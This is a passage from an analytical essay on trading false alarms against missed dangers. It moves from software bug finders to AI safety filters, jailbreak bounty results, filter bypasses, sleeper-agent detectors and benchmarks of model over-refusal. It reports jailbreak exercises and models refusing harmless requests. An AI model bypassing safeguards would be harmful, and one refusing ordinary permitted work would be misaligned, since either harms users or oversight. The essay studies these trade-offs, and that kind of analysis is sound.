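A company that starts with few false alarms can try to find more bugs later, but its customers may not welcome the additional reports. One of Coverity's customers had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work, and because the old version had missed so many bugs. Some companies still counted as users but avoided the additional reports by never upgrading or by going back to the old version.

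Removing false alarms caused less trouble, because users don't see the analysis that suppresses them. Coverity could therefore make that analysis much more sophisticated. This favours fixing missed dangers first, as long as customers put up with the false alarms until the company removes them. Designers still have to be careful, because users objected when an upgrade stopped reporting bugs that they had already inspected.

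### Why Google's developers ignored FindBugs

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's three attempts to get its developers to use FindBugs, a program that looks for bugs in Java code. In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a web page, but few developers looked at it. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important ones. During a week set aside for this work in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 percent of them but fixed only 16 percent.

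In the third attempt, FindBugs posted comments when developers reviewed each other's code. Google ended this in 2011, partly because unhelpful comments had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Developers could also adjust which comments they saw, so members of the same team saw different ones. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that only 35 developers used the command-line version of FindBugs in 2014, and 20 of them used it just once.

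False alarms were only part of the problem. Many of the warnings were about real bugs that weren't important enough to fix, and others reached developers at the wrong time. Timing made a large difference at Facebook, where engineers first ran a bug finder called Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs to developers, who fixed almost none. When the engineers had Infer comment on new code during review instead, developers fixed over 70 percent of the bugs, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate hadn't changed.

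Google's later platform, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review. Its team counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, and requires each check's rate of these to stay below 10 percent, a limit Sadowski chose somewhat arbitrarily. Developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning. If "Not useful" clicks are too common, the team disables the check until its author improves it. In January 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

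Under this definition, a correct warning counts as false if the developer doesn't understand it. For example, one check drew about one complaint a week from developers who had used a text-formatting function incorrectly. The check was right every time. The people who wrote it changed the message to explain the problem better, and the complaints stopped. If they had made the check flag less code instead, it would have missed real bugs.

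### Did these tools go on to find more serious bugs?

As Google's developers came to trust Tricorder, they asked for more checks. By January 2018, it had 146 analysers, 125 of them from outside the Tricorder team. Developers had also contributed 733 checks to Error Prone, another of Google's bug finders. Some teams wanted certain checks to block new code.

More checks don't necessarily catch a larger share of serious bugs. In 2018, the analyses Google used widely were still simple. Google had not made deeper ones a priority, partly because the infrastructure for them would have cost too much to build and partly because many would have had to raise far fewer false alarms. Google's experience is good evidence that starting with few false alarms can build trust, but weaker evidence that trust leads to catching a high share of serious bugs.

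Facebook made missed bugs a higher priority. In 2017, its engineers found that for several kinds of bug, including security flaws, more than half of the fixes were for problems that spanned more than one procedure (a named block of code). A tool that examines each procedure separately would miss these. How many false alarms Facebook tolerated depended on what a missed bug could do. It accepted few in advice on programming style, more in warnings about crashes and the most in warnings about security and privacy.

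Facebook also showed different alarms to different people. Its security engineers could see every alarm from a tool called Zoncolan, and they told the tool's developers which were false so that the analysis could be refined. Programmers saw a type of alarm during code review only after the security team had judged it reliable enough. By 2019, the team had approved about a third of the types. This is close to fixing misses before false alarms, except that specialists dealt with most of the false alarms. Zoncolan detected 43 percent of the severe security bugs that Facebook found. Engineers knew of about 11 bugs that it should have caught but didn't, and there may have been others.

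Limiting false alarms first also worked for some serious bugs. Infer's developers had planned to prove that programs were free of data races, a kind of concurrency error. To deliver a useful tool sooner, they instead designed one that would report few false races. Programmers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported in the year to March 2018. In that year, Facebook's engineers knew of no races that the tool had missed in the company's Android app, except those it missed because of three mistakes in its own code. Infer thus found a type of bug that Coverity had avoided for years, and it did so without first raising many false alarms.

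### How many users can a strict criterion lose?

In the 10,000-action example, the strict criterion catches all ten dangers and the lenient one catches seven. Suppose that people who use neither criterion catch no dangers, and that users act on every flag. If *u*<sub>S</sub> and *u*<sub>L</sub> are the numbers of people who use the strict and lenient criteria, the strict one catches more dangers overall only if

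*u*<sub>S</sub> × 1.0 > *u*<sub>L</sub> × 0.7.

The strict criterion therefore needs more than 70 percent as many users as the lenient one would have. If 1,000 people would use the lenient criterion, more than 700 must use the strict one.

The strict criterion can lose more users if people who give it up have another way to catch dangers. If non-users catch a share *n* of dangers, and *n* is less than 0.7, the condition becomes

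*u*<sub>S</sub> / *u*<sub>L</sub> > (0.7 − *n*) / (1 − *n*).

If non-users catch 40 percent of dangers, for example, the strict criterion has to keep only half the users. The strict criterion can't do worse overall if everyone who gives it up switches to the lenient one. Designers could therefore reduce the number of missed dangers by offering a lenient version to people who would otherwise use nothing.

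If the people who stop using the strict criterion face more danger than average, it must keep more of its users to catch as many dangers as the lenient one. Suppose everyone would use the lenient criterion, non-users catch nothing, and the people who leave face 1.6 times as many dangers as those who stay. That is roughly the ratio of cancer risk between Swedish women with and without a false alarm. The strict criterion must then keep about 79 percent of users, instead of the 70 percent it would need if both groups faced equal danger.

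Ignoring flags has a similar effect. If 90 percent of people keep the strict criterion but act on only 75 percent of its correct flags, they stop 67.5 percent of dangers. If everyone uses the lenient criterion and acts on its flags, they stop 70 percent.

Whether fixing missed dangers first works better also depends on whether lost users come back after the false alarms are fixed. Suppose there are ten dangers a year, and the lenient criterion stops seven of them each year. The strict criterion keeps only half its users in the first year, so it stops five. Its designers then remove most of its false alarms. If everyone comes back, it stops ten dangers in the second year, for a two-year total of 15 against the lenient criterion's 14. If nobody comes back, it still stops only five a year. Google's developers never adopted FindBugs in large numbers, but they did accept Tricorder, so people who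 reject one tool may still try a better one.

### Why people put up with false alarms

People may keep using a criterion because they have to. Airbus needed a proof that its flight software had no run-time errors, so its engineers investigated every alarm. Google's managers usually don't require developers to use bug finders, so developers have to be persuaded to use them. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding orders to respond to every alarm if operators can't check the alarms and a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots usually have such orders for collision warnings. Requiring people to use a criterion isn't enough, because they can still override its flags, as doctors often do with drug alerts.

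People also tolerate more false alarms when a miss could be disastrous, as some security analysts do with rules for severe threats. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, describes programmers who work through many false reports because a tool sometimes catches bugs that people miss. This is only one programmer's impression, but it fits the experience of Coverity, which found it easiest to sell its tool to teams that had just suffered from a serious bug and then saw the tool find it.

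A criterion for rare dangers has few chances to impress its users by catching one. Someone who takes 100 actions under the strict criterion will get about ten false alarms, but has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it catch a danger. Designers could show people dangers that the criterion caught elsewhere, or plant harmless test cases.

Making flags quick to check may be more reliable, since it helped both in the chemical plant experiments and in breast screening. The strict criterion flags 1,009 of the 10,000 actions. If each check takes eight seconds, one person can check them all and find all ten dangers in about two and a quarter hours. At ten minutes per check, the same work takes more than four 40-hour weeks.

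## What happened when AI companies made their safeguards strict first?

People who use an AI chatbot usually can't check or override the filter that refuses a request. They can reword the question, complain or switch to another company's model, but the company decides how many false alarms they get. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice started with a filter that refused far too much and then tried to fix it. It improved the first filter before releasing it to ordinary users, but released the second to the public immediately.

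### Three versions of one filter

The first filter, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, consists of AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything likely to help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden content, and has a language model generate examples of both. The rules allow an explanation of household chemicals, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

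Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a prototype safeguard that prioritized resistance to attack and refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

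In a sample of these attacks, about 14 percent succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, compared with 0.5 percent after the researchers added the prototype. Refusing 44 percent of requests at random would have cut the rate only to about 8 percent. The prototype therefore distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it refused too many requests to be practical.

The researchers then improved their methods and applied them to the same rules. Refusals fell from 44 percent to about 1.74 percent of traffic, and fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded. But the attackers had been trying to beat the prototype, so their attacks may have been a weaker test of the new version.

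The version that Anthropic publicised in early 2025 increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but it had narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons. Part of the fall from 44 percent therefore came from changing what counted as a danger. The increase was only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes it as not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes the successor, which again covers all four kinds of weapon.

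| Version | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Resistance to attack | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% | 0.5% of sampled attacks succeeded (14% without the filter) | High |
| Early 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 4.4% of computer-generated attacks succeeded (86% without the filter) | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | 0.05% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | about 1% |

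Each version faced different attacks, so the figures in the third column do not show which version was strongest.

### What reduced the refusals

Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the description of harmless content, so the classifiers had more examples of what to allow. They also added more translated and reworded examples and changed the thresholds. Changing the thresholds alone would have let more attacks through, so the other changes must have made the classifiers better at telling attacks from harmless content, at least for the attacks in the sample.

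The researchers also changed how they chose the thresholds, which in the prototype had favoured catching attacks. For the early 2025 version, they first set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of ordinary conversations. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits, much as a security team works to a fixed number of alerts. They had therefore stopped putting missed attacks first before the filter was ready for use.

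Cunningham and colleagues made two larger changes. One was to have the filter judge each answer together with the request that led to it. The older filter judged them separately, and attackers had learned to exploit this. The change roughly halved the number of serious weaknesses per attempt but required 50% more computation.

To reduce the computation needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. A probe that uses the main model's internal activity, and needs almost no extra computation, checks all traffic. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, it passes about 550 (5.5 percent) to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system refuses about five (0.05 percent). As in HIV screening, a flag from the first test leads only to another test.

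The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed with a classifier's less than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The system combines the two scores instead of letting the classifier override the probe, so a strong warning from the probe still affects the result.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the two figures come from different samples and rules. In a more direct comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073 percent of traffic and the final one 0.050 percent, a drop of about a third. An intermediate design refused only 0.036 percent, but it cost about eight times as much to run and testers found weaknesses in it more often.

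### Testing resistance again

Anthropic ran automated tests on the early 2025 version and also had people attack it. In a public challenge that February, 339 people got past the safeguards on at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, after an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

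In automated tests, this version had seemed about as strong as the prototype, which had survived a similar amount of human testing. The repair may have let dangers back in, but the challenge also graded answers automatically and gave participants much quicker feedback than the earlier test, which made attacks easier to develop. To measure the repair's effect, Anthropic would have had to run the same challenge on both versions.

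The tests of the successor are easier to compare. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one. At the older design's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in the final design, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The two intermediate designs also did better than the older one, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although the questions and rewards changed between tests.

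Whether a safeguard passes testing also depends on who attacks it. Although no participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate two-stage design, experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### When the model itself refuses

Models can also refuse too much because of their own training. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them. In 2024, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, which contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Models that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, as one would expect if developers had mostly faced similar trade-offs between the two errors and struck different balances.

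Newer models can differ in more than their thresholds. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of ways to screen biological sequences for danger, reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with each type of sequence.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

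If scores follow bell curves of equal width, Sonnet 5 would refuse only about 40 percent of toxins if its threshold were adjusted to match Opus 4.8's lower false alarm rate. Opus 4.8 therefore separates toxins from harmless items much better than Sonnet 5 does. Haiku 4.5 raised almost no false alarms and would have ranked first on a benchmark of only harmless prompts, but it also approved every toxin.

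A refusal is still a poor substitute for a screening result. The models were supposed to help identify dangerous sequences, but refusing to examine a sequence doesn't classify it as dangerous.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was safe and then either answer fully or refuse. To avoid that choice, it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. During training, OpenAI rewards the model for being as helpful as its safety rules allow and penalises unsafe answers according to how serious they are. Someone who asks how to ignite fireworks might get general safety advice without the technical details that would also help a bomb-maker.

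According to OpenAI, this made answers to ambiguous requests both safer and more helpful than those of an earlier model, and the remaining unsafe answers were less serious. A partial answer reduces the harm from both errors, because a harmless user gets some help and a dangerous one gets less than a full answer would give. Partial answers also make the errors harder to count, because researchers have to decide how much an answer can leave out before it becomes a false alarm.

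### Strict safeguards for a whole model

Companies can also flag an entire model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. These included filters to stop the model from helping with weapons and stronger security to prevent its theft. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

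Anthropic was strict about which model to protect but lenient about which requests to block. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company said it was targeting only the most harmful misuses. Its reward programme found one universal jailbreak, which it fixed. Because the filters were narrow, the precaution caused ordinary users little trouble, even if Opus 4 was harmless. With a filter like the prototype, wrongly judging the model dangerous would have meant needlessly blocking nearly half its traffic.

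Anthropic didn't extend the precaution to every later model. It released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under the less strict ASL-2 because it judged that the risk was limited. But by June 2026 it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of biological requests was enough for its most capable models, and it later concluded that one new model, Claude Fable 5, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. That conclusion doesn't show whether Opus 4 could have done so a year earlier.

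### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with very broad filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It explained in the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had deliberately made the filters stricter than ideal and planned to reduce false alarms afterwards. When a filter flags a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a false alarm is less disruptive than an outright refusal would be, but still a nuisance for anyone who needs the stronger model.

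The filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. For example, if 3 percent of sessions were about biology, a filter that flagged all of them would intervene in only 3 percent of sessions overall. An average over all users can therefore look acceptable even when people in one profession can hardly use the model.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported method more than 99 percent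 of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* argues that a filter adjusted to stop one known method does nothing against unknown ones. Anthropic's answer is a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. An attacker who gets only slightly past the filter may get the model to answer one of these requests but not a dangerous one. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer the dangerous requests too.

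In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, described harmless uses in more detail with experts' help, and retrained the filter. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through, but professional research in areas such as virology does not.

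Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous research requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. A company can also reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold, which makes it miss more dangerous requests. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to remove 85 percent of the false alarms would increase the miss rate from 1 to about 7.5 percent. Anthropic retrained its filter, so much of the improvement was probably real, but an outsider can't tell how much.

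Anthropic next loosened its cybersecurity filters. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from letting the model look for software flaws, as long as it doesn't write code to exploit them. That changes what the filters are supposed to catch, so the 60 percent isn't a measure of better detection. Two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested the new filters, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

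### Complaints from researchers

Scientists were still running into false alarms that September. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a laboratory method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four freely downloadable models answered, and an expert graded the best answer from the downloadable models above Opus 5's. This was only one question, but it suggests that a strict filter may send users to models with fewer safeguards. The number of dangers the filter prevents then depends on how much those models can help an attacker.

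The refusal also shows that false alarms can return with a new model. Anthropic had reduced the false alarms on Fable 5 only the month before, but Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, according to the message the researcher received. The second stage, reducing false alarms, has to start again, as with intrusion detection at a new site.

Users can report a false alarm only if they know a filter has intervened, so a company that hides a filter from attackers loses the easiest evidence for fixing it. Anthropic at first did not tell users when some of Fable 5's safeguards intervened. After a backlash, it apologised and made these safeguards visible. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false alarms while it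 improved them. It also asked users to report mistaken flags.

Even a user who sees the flag may not know what caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text the user never wrote can set off a filter even when the question is harmless.

### Different thresholds for different people

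Some requests are useful to a defender and an attacker for the same reason, so checking the wording can't show which of them is asking. Anthropic's alternative is to check who is asking. It already exempted some users from its earlier weapons filters after examining their organisations, their compliance with its rules and their information security.

By October 2026 Anthropic's public models blocked most cybersecurity work, but approved security teams could apply for one of three levels of access with looser filters, which Anthropic describes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A similar programme covers the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the company's strongest model for both fields as available only to approved organisations.

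Such programmes make sense even if everyone agrees on how bad a missed danger is, because approved users should make dangerous requests less often. Suppose one request in 1,000 from the public is dangerous, but only one in 100,000 from approved users. At the error rates in the 10,000-action example, a company that considers a missed danger 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should use the strict criterion for the public and the lenient one for approved users.

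The calculation depends on approval lowering the base rate of misuse. Attackers have a strong reason to steal an approved account, and an approved employee may misuse the model. Approval is also harder to get for some people who need it. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and an independent researcher may struggle to pass checks designed for institutions.

### Reporting both errors

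*PSA* proposes judging alignment classifiers by their sensitivity at fixed, low false alarm rates, an idea from privacy research. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with near certainty is a serious threat, but it might have the same area under its ROC curve as an attack that does slightly better than guessing about everyone. The post also recommends drawing the curve on logarithmic scales, which spread out the region where false alarms are rare.

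The post responded to Anthropic's tests of detectors for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal makes them misbehave. Nearly all the detectors had an area under the curve of about 99 percent, so these scores did little to show which detector would work best in practice. A reply to the post provided the recommended graph and sensitivities.

Cunningham and colleagues follow much the same principle. They set several classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of a standard collection of conversations, then compare how many attacks get through. This shows whether a design is better or merely stricter. The announcements about Fable 5 and 5.1 instead give percentage reductions in interventions, but not the sensitivity before and after the changes.

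A fixed false alarm rate is informative only if readers know which harmless cases it covers. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A company that wanted to show how much its filter hinders researchers would report the rate separately for chemistry, biology and security work. It would also have to report how well the filter works against people trying to beat it.

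### A deliberate order, with commercial reasons

Anthropic deliberately made its safeguards strict first in both cases. Sharma and colleagues set the prototype's thresholds to resist attacks, but they also listed low refusal rates among the requirements for a usable system. With Fable 5, the company announced on the first day, before customers had complained, that it had made the filters too strict and would loosen them later.

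But making the safeguards strict first was also good for business. Anthropic writes that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. By blocking nearly all of biology, it could sell the model to everyone else in the meantime. The false alarms were partly a result of releasing the model early, since the realistic alternative to the strict filter was a later release. Biologists lost little, because they would otherwise have had to wait for Fable 5 and could still use the weaker model.

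Commercial pressure probably affected the pace of the repairs too. Anthropic presented the looser filters in Fable 5.1, alongside lower prices, as a response to customer feedback. In June, government pressure had led Anthropic to make its cybersecurity filter stricter over a bypass it considered minor. Customers notice false alarms and governments react to publicised bypasses, but neither will notice a gradual rise in unreported missed dangers. As of late 2026, Anthropic was still promising fewer false alarms on Fable 5.2.
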